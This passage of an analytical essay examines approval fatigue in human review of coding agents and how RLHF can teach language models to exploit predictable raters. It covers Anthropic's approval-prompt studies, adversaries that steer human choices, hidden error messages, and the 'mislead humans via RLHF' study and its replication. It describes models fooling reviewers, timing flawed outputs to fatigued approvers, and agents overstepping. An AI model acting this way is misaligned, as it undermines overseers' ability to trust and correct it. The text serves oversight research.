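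People who look less at a warning may still heed it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on students' own phones. Each weekday, the students had to install and rank three apps from an unfamiliar app store, which the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. Four permissions were off limits, including deleting the user's photos and charging purchases to their credit card. Students had to pass a quiz on these four before they started, and were told they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps.

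Among the 102 students analyzed, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. The refusal rate fell only from 87% to 76% among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so rarity can't explain the decline. The quiz rules out ignorance, and students still rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average when the experiment ended. Refusals fell by 32 percentage points in the group whose warnings always looked the same, and by 11 in the other group. Students in both groups might have grown less cautious because nothing bad had happened, or grown tired of looking for another app. But because the groups had the same experience and incentives, about two thirds of the decline in the first group seems to come from the warnings' unchanging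 appearance.

This is the best evidence that repetition alone can make people accept things they know they should refuse. It shows that the students became less attentive, but not that they had formed a habit of pressing "accept".

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code is a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user to approve each command that could change something. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and argues that a rate this high suggests many are clicking "reflexively". An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and called the problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

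But if 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfect approver would also approve 97%. The approval rate depends on the share of commands that are dangerous (*b*), the share of harmless commands the approver refuses (*r*), and the share of dangerous commands she approves, which is her false approval rate (*f*).

Approval rate = (1 − b) × (1 − r) + b × f

If 1% of commands are dangerous, an approver who catches all of them has an approval rate only one percentage point lower than an approver who catches none. The table compares an approver who stops every dangerous command with another who stops only one in seven of them. Neither refuses any harmless commands.

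| Dangerous commands per 1,000 | Approval rate, stops all | Approval rate, stops one in seven | Dangerous commands the second approver accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97.0% | 99.6% | 26 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 9 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.9 |

The rarer dangerous commands are, the harder it is to distinguish the two approvers by their approval rates. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, an approval rate of 97% would mean that most of the commands users refuse are harmless, perhaps because users want the agent to do something else.

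Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts a task, so they don't accept everything the agent proposes. But a plan is much more likely than a single command to give people a reason to say no, because they may prefer to solve the problem another way. Plans are also easier to judge than commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for permission, finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on one line, which is the least informative format.

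The 97% also excludes prompts that users have disabled. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Its explanation is that users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

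Switching off the prompts to save effort is a choice, and closer to satisficing than to habit. Someone who does this may also be overseeing the agent in another way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that those who watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. New users of Claude Code let about 20% of their sessions run with full automatic approval, and experienced users grant more autonomy, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users could be complacent, or they could be responding sensibly to an agent that has earned some trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied how software practitioners decide on permissions, warns against assuming that repeated approval shows trust, since it may instead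 come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work.

### One dangerous command per session

To test whether approvers miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, whatever the tester answered.

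Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, a false approval rate of 86.4%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These results are stronger evidence than the approval rate because the right answer was known in advance. But repetition within the session can't be the main reason for the misses, since testers already missed about 83% early on and the later rate was only 12 points higher. They could have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work, though the study didn't measure that.

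The decline is also less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is across testers rather than between one tester's early and late answers. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or whether the vendor randomized the timing of the swap. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start.

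The setting could have skewed the results in either direction. People usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, but the testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that a dangerous command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. Developers working on a real database might do better.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual review. Its alternative, auto mode, checks each action with an AI classifier, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The classifier caught 800 that a tester had approved and missed six that testers had caught. Anthropic sells the agent and says teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so it benefits if customers stop reviewing by hand. That doesn't make the count of 143 wrong, but the study compared the classifier with only one version of manual review. A clearer prompt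 or ten minutes of training might have improved the testers' score considerably.

The company also compared the two modes in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. In the earlier post, Anthropic said that the classifier had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped, and that it was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In the August post, the company still advises people to review changes to such infrastructure themselves.

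### Habit, threshold or not understanding

The simplest explanation for the high initial miss rate is that many testers didn't recognise the danger. Anthropic calls the commands clearly dangerous, but doesn't report whether testers could identify them when asked directly. In the analysis of mishandled files, uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports, typically because they showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. The students in the app-store experiment, who had just passed a quiz on four risks in plain English, caught 87% at first. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the gap between 87% and 17% is what we would expect if knowing what to look for matters a great deal.

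Failure to understand the commands can't explain the decline, however, unless testers somehow got worse at reading them. Tiredness could explain it, since anyone who has answered 50 prompts has also been working for longer. A rising threshold for refusing commands could too. Suppose an approver initially thinks that about one command in 20 might be dangerous. After 50 harmless ones, a standard rule for updating such estimates would lower hers to about one in 70, and she could reasonably want stronger evidence before refusing. If she is responding to what she has learned about the agent, her behaviour is goal-directed, even though she becomes more likely to approve a dangerous command.

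Habit would also produce a decline, and refusal rates alone might not distinguish habit from a rising threshold. The estimates here assume that testers refused 3% of harmless commands early in the session, which is the share of all prompts that ordinary users refuse. If testers' sensitivity stayed the same and only their threshold rose, the fall from 17% to 5% in refusals of dangerous commands implies that refusals of harmless ones would fall to about 0.5%. If testers instead began to approve about 70% of prompts without reading them, that rate would fall to about 0.9%. Both predictions rest on simplified models, and they are too close together to show which explanation is right.

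Measuring how long people look at each command would be more informative. An approver with a high threshold still reads a dangerous command before allowing it, so she should usually spend longer on it than on a routine one. An approver acting out of habit should spend the same short time on both and be unable to say afterwards what she approved. Letting approvers withdraw an approval within a few seconds, as Fleck and Mitroff did in their search experiments, would show how often they had noticed the danger but clicked too soon.

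A stricter test would vary how many prompts people had answered while keeping their working time the same, and would randomize when the dangerous command appeared. Each person would also have to judge the same kinds of command without time pressure, to show that they understood them. If more repetition still led to more false approvals, tiredness and misunderstanding would be unlikely explanations. The test would need few dangerous commands per person, because planted items can themselves reduce misses. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found this reduction when people received feedback on the planted items.

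## How training could exploit a predictable rater

Testers in Anthropic's study made mistakes, but no AI system had learned to cause them, and the coding agent gained nothing from them. A system can benefit from people's mistakes only if the mistakes are predictable enough for training to find and reward them.

Exploitability is how much approval a system can gain from a rater's predictable responses without doing the task better. If a confident opening sentence raises an answer's chance of approval from 50% to 60% without improving the answer, the rater's exploitability through that cue is 10 percentage points. A rater can have a high false approval rate and still not be exploitable. Someone who approves everything accepts every flawed output, but her exploitability is zero because no cue can raise her approval further. Training on her approvals wouldn't push a system towards confident sentences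 or any other behaviour.

Selection alone could lead a system to benefit from raters' predictable responses, as it did for the orchids, if training makes approved outputs more common. Training against a learned model of how people respond could also lead the system to produce whatever that model approves. Or the system could reason about its raters and plan around their weaknesses. Ordinary RLHF already combines selection with a learned model, because the reward model predicts raters' judgements. Only deliberate planning requires the system to know it has raters.

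### When a cue is worth more than a correct answer

A small model can show when exploitation would pay. Its numbers are invented for illustration. A rater approves or rejects single answers, and the surface cue is a confident tone. With probability *h* she answers from habit, approving any answer that sounds confident and rejecting any that doesn't. Otherwise she deliberates, and approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of flawed ones, whatever their tone. If *q* is the share she approves when she deliberates, then:

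P(approves a confident answer) = h + (1 − h) × q

P(approves a plain answer) = (1 − h) × q

| Answer | Approved when h = 0.2 | Approved when h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 92% | 96% |
| Correct but plain | 72% | 36% |
| Flawed but confident | 36% | 68% |
| Flawed and plain | 16% | 8% |

A rater who answers from habit 20% of the time is twice as likely to approve a plain correct answer as a confident flawed one, but if she answers from habit 60% of the time, she is almost twice as likely to approve the flawed one.

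In this model, a confident tone always adds *h* to the chance of approval, so *h* is the rater's exploitability. Correctness adds 0.7 × (1 − *h*), which shrinks as she deliberates less. The two are equal when *h* = 0.7/1.7, or about 0.41, and above that a confident tone raises the chance of approval more than correctness does.

A correct and confident answer scores highest at every value of *h*. If a system can easily look up the right dose of a medicine, training will favour stating that dose confidently, and the rater's habit does little harm. Exploiting the habit helps a system score higher only when the correct answer is hard or impossible to find, or when it can't honestly sound confident because the evidence is mixed.

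Habit also reduces the penalty needed to outweigh the reward for being correct. Among confident answers, being correct earns an extra 56 points of approval at h = 0.2 but only 28 at h = 0.6. Suppose developers also penalise long reasoning, and the reasoning needed for a correct answer carries a penalty equivalent to 40 points. Training will then favour doing the reasoning for the rater with h = 0.2 and skipping it for the rater with h = 0.6.

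Training can exploit a cue only up to a point if the cue is either present or absent. Once every answer sounds confident, tone no longer helps one answer beat another, and only the rater's deliberate judgements separate them. Length has no such limit, since one answer can always be longer than another.

No one has measured *h* for people who rate AI outputs. The model also probably oversimplifies habit, because a real habit would influence a judgement more often than decide it. Regardless of these details, the flip happens whenever a cue brings more approval than correctness does.

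### Asking three raters instead of one

If three raters each approve an answer with probability *p*, independently of one another, the chance that at least two approve is:

P(majority approves) = 3p² − 2p³

At h = 0.2, the majority approves a flawed but confident answer 30% of the time, down from 36% for a single rater. At h = 0.6, it approves the same answer 76% of the time, up from 68%. Voting makes an error less likely when each rater has a below 50% chance of making it, and more likely when that chance is above 50%. With 11 raters, the figures would be 17% and 90%.

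Assuming independence is generous, because three raters who share a habit may also lapse into it at the same time. If something about the item or the time of day makes them all lapse together, the panel will approve the flawed answer whenever that happens. At h = 0.2, it would do so at least 20% of the time, however many raters were added, while a very large panel of independent raters would almost never approve it.

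UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* treats systematic error by raters as a problem in training design. It lists pooling several raters' judgements, weighted by their confidence, as an open question. In this model, the weights would help only if raters felt less confident when they answered from habit, but a practised response may well feel easy and therefore certain.

### Selection without intent

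To see how approval rates could change what a system does, consider a question on which the evidence is mixed. A language model gives a correct but plain answer 90% of the time and a flawed but confident one 10% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of training on a reward with a penalty for large changes:

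new share of an answer ∝ old share × e^(β × score)

The parameter β is the strength of the training pressure. A reward model that fits the approvals exactly would score each answer by its log-odds of approval, the logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection. Putting the approval rates from the illustration into the formula gives these shares of flawed answers:

| Training pressure β | Flawed share, h = 0.2 | Flawed share, h = 0.6 |
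|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 86% |

The same training procedure almost eliminates the flawed answers in one case and makes them the norm in the other.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated with e^(β × score) across the answers the model already gives. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the size of the change also depends on how much the model's answers vary. If the model never or always gives the flawed answer, there is nothing to amplify. Raters' habits therefore affect a model that reliably gives the right answer much less than one that gives it only sometimes.

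The paper applies the rule to sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Its mathematics assumes unlimited data, so more ratings wouldn't fix the bias it describes. When training pressure is weak, the bias depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one.

That average can favour correction even when raters lean towards agreement on most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, and choose the correction 99% of the time on the tenth. The average log-odds of choosing agreement are then about −0.1, which favours correction. If this applies to habit, careful, near-unanimous judgements on a few pairs could outweigh a weak habit on many. Under strong training pressure, though, a handful of bad answers with very high scores can dominate the outcome.

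Shapira and colleagues also checked how often public reward models favor replies that agree with a user's wrong answer. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with the models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies then made a language model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others, as the theory predicts.

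These results support the claim that training strengthens whatever raters approve, but they don't show that habit causes the bias. Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers suspect that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the same person writes the question and rates the replies, but they haven't tested this.

A rater can also reward a bad output because she can't see what is wrong with it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. A person who sees no error message can't tell whether the installation failed silently or the assistant did nothing. If she takes the optimistic view, training favours hiding the errors.

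"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if people judge from partial information, RLHF rewards a system for how good its work looks to them. If the resulting system falls short of the best one, it must show what the paper calls deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means making people overestimate its work by more than the best system would. Overjustification means sacrificing some real quality to make a better impression, for instance by producing needlessly detailed logs.

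A habitual rater could produce the same incentives, since a sentence she doesn't read affects her rating no more than one hidden from her. This is an inference, because the proof concerns a rater who uses everything she sees. The remedies also differ, since a log that shows the error would help the rater in the proof but might not help one who has stopped reading logs.

Lang and colleagues measure overestimation error, the amount by which a person's estimate of an outcome exceeds its true value. Exploitability is narrower. A rater who can't read Finnish may overestimate every translation from it, but a system gains from this only if it can change something that makes her overestimate one translation more than another.

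### Adversaries trained on simulated people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a machine could learn how people respond and then steer their responses. They first trained a neural network to predict the choices of people playing a simple game. They then used this network as a simulated player and trained a second system, the adversary, to steer it through reinforcement learning, because training directly on people would have taken far too many games. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

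In one game, people chose between two squares 100 times, earning a cent whenever the chosen square held a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would hold one. Its aim was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game.

The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target square 70% of the time, though equal rewards might suggest 50%. The simulated player, trained on data from 484 other people, had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so most of what the adversary learned in simulation also worked on people. The adversary tended to put the other square's rewards on rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so people seldom found them.

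Even so, 50% may be too low a baseline, because an unoptimised schedule can also sway people. *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which introduced the game, reports simulations in which the player chose the target 55% of the time under a naive schedule. The figure was 64% under a schedule optimised for the simulated player and 53% under one optimised for the wrong theory of how the player learns.

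The second game is closer to an approver's work. People had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, which appeared on 90% of the 350 trials, and not press it when they saw another. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, not how many of each appeared, and it received no information about how a particular person was doing. The 139 people who faced its ordering made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

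Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, but the adversary could control only the timing of the rare stop signals. It spread them through the task and placed more of them towards the end, when people in the training data had been more likely to press by mistake. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the result describes people who were paying reasonable attention.

The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then less and less, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

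Another version, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap between them in games with 155 people. A system that predicts people's responses well can therefore serve their interests as well as harm them.

None of the games established a habit in Dickinson's sense. People in the squares game were pursuing money and responding sensibly to the rewards they found. In the stop-signal game, pressing too readily at least resembles a habit, though half an hour's practice would rarely create a lasting one. The adversaries exploited predictability, and habit is only one source of it. A rater who deliberately relies on a sound rule of thumb would be just as vulnerable to a system that learned the rule.

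Adversaries worked much less well on a kind of learner they hadn't trained on. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a simulated player that followed the model-free formula for *Q*, and it got that player to choose the target 73.4% of the time. It got the simulated human to choose the target only 58.1% of the time, and the adversary trained on human data got the Q-learner to do so 55.2% of the time. These simulated results suggest that an adversary needs an accurate model of the learner it is trying to influence, and that a system tuned to one group of raters might gain less from another group with different habits.

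However, a later experiment casts some doubt on how much a learned model adds. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) entered a hand-written rule in a competition based on the squares game, with the same limits on rewards. They thought people like regularity, so their rule gave rewards on the target square in an easily followed pattern, which broke off if the player tried the other square.

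The hand-written rule produced 69.8% target choices among 262 people, about the same as the trained adversary, and beat every other entry. People also chose the target faster than the alternative, and on average they won no more money than they would have by choosing at random. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) nevertheless concludes that quantitative models of choice were the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. The two conclusions may rest on different entries, because some schedules in the competition were fixed in advance, while the hand-written rule reacted to each player. Either way, a system wouldn't need a detailed theory of its raters to influence them, and one reliable regularity in their behaviour might be enough.

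### What the adversary did to people's responses

The 2026 follow-up *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, reanalysed two of the three games. The researchers fitted people's choices with neural networks so small that it is possible to see what each part contributes. For each kind of event, such as choosing a square and winning nothing, they calculated the preference the network would settle into if that event kept happening.

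In the squares game, the adversary seems to have changed only how people responded to winning nothing. After an unrewarded choice of one of the squares, their preference reversed, from −0.24 to 1.11 on a log-odds scale. Their responses to winning didn't change reliably. In the stop-signal game, the tendency on stop trials also changed sign, from −2.81 to 1.32.

If this is right, manipulation could be hard to notice in ordinary work, because most of a person's responses would look normal. A manipulated rater, for example, might judge most pairs as she always did but no longer react to one kind of flaw. George and colleagues also published a second abstract that describes the change as a reshaping of the "entire attractor landscape", but the figures fit the narrower description better.

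They report that a person's starting tendencies predicted how far the adversary would shift them (their susceptibility), with a correlation of −0.60, and that the 36% who resisted had started out almost indifferent. They propose auditing records of people's behaviour for unusual drift. However, if susceptibility means the change from the starting point, as the units suggest, people who start low will tend to show a larger rise, producing a negative correlation even when their starting point has no influence on where they end up.

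### From a simulated player to a reward model

The adversary's training resembles RLHF, with the reward model in place of the simulated player and the language model in place of the adversary. This comparison is an inference, since Dezfouli and colleagues didn't study RLHF.

The simulated player in the squares and trust games tracked what each person had already done. A standard reward model scores an answer without information about who will judge it or how long that person has been working. It can therefore pass on habits that many raters share, but not a habit that one rater shows only late in the day. This makes it closer to the adversary in the stop-signal game, which had information only about people's average behavior and achieved a modest effect.

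A language model may also exploit flaws in the reward model that the raters don't have. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary can push a simulated person into situations absent from the training data, where its predictions are poor. Machines and people can also differ in how easily they are fooled. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that image changes designed to fool machine vision also sway people, but far less than they sway machines.

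Repeated rounds of RLHF with fresh ratings should correct many of the reward model's own mistakes but leave the raters' shared habits in place. If a language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly but raters dislike, raters will reject them in the next round, and the updated reward model will score them lower. Answers that raters approve out of habit will keep winning approval, so their scores will stay high.

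### Influence without control over rewards

The adversaries in the squares and trust games decided what people earned. A chatbot controls only what its raters read, so the more relevant experiments are ones in which a system changed the information people saw but not their pay.

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin modeled people's decisions in four tasks: guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000, guessing whether a defendant will reoffend, judging whether a text is politically biased, and judging whether a text is toxic. People saw an AI system's recommendation and an explanation of which features or words counted for and against it. Li and Yin trained a small network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task, and it predicted new decisions with 65–79% accuracy.

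Li and Yin then used the network to alter the explanations, but not the recommendations, to make people's decisions less fair to a particular group. In three of the tasks, decisions became significantly less fair on one of two measures than with standard explanations. In the toxicity task, the difference was marginal. People rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than the standard ones. When Li and Yin used the same method to improve decisions instead, accuracy rose in three tasks.

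This is better evidence about raters than the coin game, because two of the tasks involved judging text and the experimenters changed only the presentation. It also shows that a rough model of people, built from a few hundred to about 1,200 decisions per task, can be enough to sway them. But each participant made only 15 decisions, so habits can't have formed during the experiment. People who don't know whether a stranger reoffended also have little to rely on except the explanation, so raters who can check an answer might be harder to sway.

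*Learning to Lie* (2025), a small study of 25 teams of people, supports the same conclusion. The teams worked with an AI assistant that helped them for ten rounds and then tried to undermine them for 15. When the assistant used a model learned from data, the teams scored significantly lower than expected from their first ten rounds (p < 0.01). When it used a model taken from psychological theory, the drop could have been chance (p = 0.12). With only 12 or 13 teams in each condition, the size of the difference is uncertain. Unlike the result from the hand-written rule in the squares game, this one favours learning from data.

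### Choosing the moment

A rater may be easier to exploit at her worst moment than she is on average. Suppose *h* is 0.2 in the first half of her shift and 0.6 in the second, and a system can give either correct but plain answers or flawed but confident ones.

| What the system does | First half | Second half | Whole shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct but plain | 72% | 36% | 54% |
| Always flawed but confident | 36% | 68% | 52% |
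| Correct in the first half, flawed in the second | 72% | 68% | 70% |

A system does slightly better by being correct if it can't tell the two halves of a shift apart. If it can, it gains 16 points by switching between correct and flawed answers, and half of its answers are flawed. A rater could therefore look safe on an average over the whole shift even though a system could exploit her.

A model that produces answers for later rating has no obvious way to detect the rater's condition. A coding agent may be able to, because it works with the approver in real time and might have a record of how many prompts she has answered and how quickly. In the competition, the hand-written rule reacted to each player's choices, and its two versions beat the best fixed schedule by about five percentage points. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of reacting to choices from the benefit of the particular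 rule used.

An agent could learn to switch to careless actions at the right moment without planning to. If its input includes the number of earlier prompts, training could link careless actions to high numbers, just as it could link confidence to approval. With a deliberate strategy, the system would also represent the approver, predict her response and choose an action for its effect on her. Lang and colleagues distinguish their result from this kind of deception, including the hypothetical case in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while planning to take control. UK AISI also treats auditing models that may be scheming as a separate problem from systematic error in ratings.

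Selection can strengthen only behavior that ratings have already rewarded, so a developer could in principle find the bias beforehand by testing the reward model on pairs of responses that differ only in the cue. That test would not detect a weakness that no earlier rating had rewarded, but a system that reasons about its approver could still use it.

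## Whether language models have exploited raters' routines

In theory, a language model can learn to exploit its raters' predictable responses without intending to. The best-known evidence that this happens in practice comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge language models before and after RLHF, and found that the training made the models' mistakes harder to catch. A second team has since rerun part of the experiment and argues that faults in the set-up caused much of the effect.

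### Judging a model before and after training

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, along with two possible answers. It picked one and argued for it. A rater then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage on the screen. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and a rater had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. Raters could run the program on their own test cases.

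Wen and colleagues used 35 raters for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten students with programming experience for the programming task. Raters didn't know whether an output came from the trained model or the original one. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because other people had answered the reading questions without a time limit and each programming problem came with a thorough set of tests.

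They trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. The other imitated visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two models' answers. The team had too few human judgements to train a reward model for the programs, so they wrote a simple rule instead.

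| | Reading, trained on judgements of arguments | Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so the extra approval didn't reflect better work. The false approval rate covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which keeps the comparison fair. In the reading task, raters approved 65% to 70% of these wrong answers after the model was trained. They would have done better by tossing a coin, since they would have approved only about half.

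Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the case, made more errors with the trained model, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. The statistical evidence is weakest for the programs (p = 0.049), because only ten people judged them.

### A routine without carelessness

The programming result comes closest to showing that a system exploited a routine. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that raters checked a program mainly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, and avoided complicated inputs. To imitate this routine in training, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available for the problem.

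The rule imitated the raters well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, close to the raters' correlation with each other (0.63) and higher than the correlation between their verdicts and whether the program was actually correct (0.49).

After training, the model could produce faulty programs that passed every test a rater wrote, even though it had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read and had fewer of the slips that raters tended to look for first. Raters who couldn't follow a program's logic relied on testing it, and training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests.

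Carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Raters spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs and 540 on each of the original's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model's programs. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models. Wen and colleagues had also dropped careless people during a practice phase, including those who blindly agreed with the model's arguments, which reduced the reading group from 45 to 35 and the programming group from 20 to 10. Raters also earned more for correct judgements, and a confident verdict on a program could earn $9 if it was correct but only $1 if it was wrong.

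A short calculation shows how people can work as hard as before and still do worse. If each simple test exposes a faulty program with probability *c*, independently of the others, then *n* tests catch it with probability

P(caught) = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

Suppose that *c*, the chance that one simple test exposes a faulty program, is 0.5 before training. Three tests then catch 88% of faulty programs. If training favours programs that survive simple tests, *c* might fall to 0.1. Three tests would then catch 27%, and five would catch only 41%. A single test of a different kind that exposes half of the faulty programs would catch more than five of the usual tests. These numbers are invented, but they show why putting more effort into a fixed routine gives little protection once a system has adapted to it.

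It is less clear that the routine was a habit. Ten raters judged 500 programs, two for each of 250 problems, so each rater judged about 50 if every program got one verdict. That is little practice compared with the 4,000 trials in Hardwick's experiment. Writing simple tests is also a sensible way to spend ten minutes on a hard problem, so raters may have been using a heuristic that they would have dropped if they had known it no longer worked. Wen and colleagues could have checked by telling some raters that the trained model's faulty programs usually pass simple tests. If those raters had understood this and still written the same tests, the routine would have looked more like a habit.

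In the reading task, missing information is a better explanation than habit. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 3,700 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, but raters had only three. However carefully they deliberated, they had to rely heavily on the model's argument and the parts of the passage they managed to find.

The experiment also didn't test whether raters' habits affect training. The rewards came from unhurried judges, Chatbot Arena visitors and a hand-written rule, and the raters who made the mistakes only judged the results after training. So the study is evidence for one step in the argument about habit, that training on an imperfect substitute for human judgment can produce outputs that fool people.

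When Wen and colleagues instead trained models directly on correctness, the models got better at both tasks and false approvals rose much less.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that they had planned to build on this work. Using the original code for the reading task with Chatbot Arena votes, they got the same pattern in training, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave a single letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The model that Wen's team had started from already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

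They traced this to the code, which cut each passage after a few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. These classifications are reasonable evidence, since GPT-4o answered correctly from the full passage more than 90% of the time.

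The reward model had even less information, since it received the question, the two answers and the argument but none of the passage. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check it, which left little to reward except how convincing the argument sounded. Exploitation is worthwhile when correctness is difficult or impossible to achieve, and this is an extreme case.

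Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage. They also replaced the language model, Llama 2, with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. The reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls, disappeared.

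They also ran a version with the new model and prompts but, as in the original experiment, shortened the passages for the language model and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, but the reward hacking didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn the right answers, but it doesn't by itself explain the reward hacking, which seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts as well. In their summary, they attribute all of it to the missing text, which goes further than this result allows. Still, as they point out, a finding that disappears when the model or prompt changes is fragile.

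In their rerun, Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would approve the retrained model's wrong answers. That model is still wrong 28% of the time, and its wrong answers might be just as persuasive as before.

Even then, raters would probably approve fewer wrong answers in total. In the original experiment, about half of the trained model's answers were wrong and raters approved about 70% of the wrong ones, so roughly 35% of all answers were approved errors. If 28% of answers were wrong and the false approval rate stayed the same, the figure would be 20%. That is slightly below the roughly 24% for a model that is wrong about half the time and has the original false approval rate of 46.7%.

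There is less evidence against the programming result, partly because it has had less scrutiny. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited the length of the programs. They suspect that the limit encouraged dense programs, which are harder to read. But they didn't retrain the programming model, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

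Jiaxin Wen, the first author of the original study, told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model lacked the passage because human judges in earlier research hadn't had the full text either. In a fuller reply, Wen's team said it had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check a long article in the time they have and a reward model without the article is a fair imitation of them. It added that training software commonly cuts long inputs, especially for developers with less computing power, and that nothing in the set-up prompted or directly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues answer that the earlier judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentioned the cuts.

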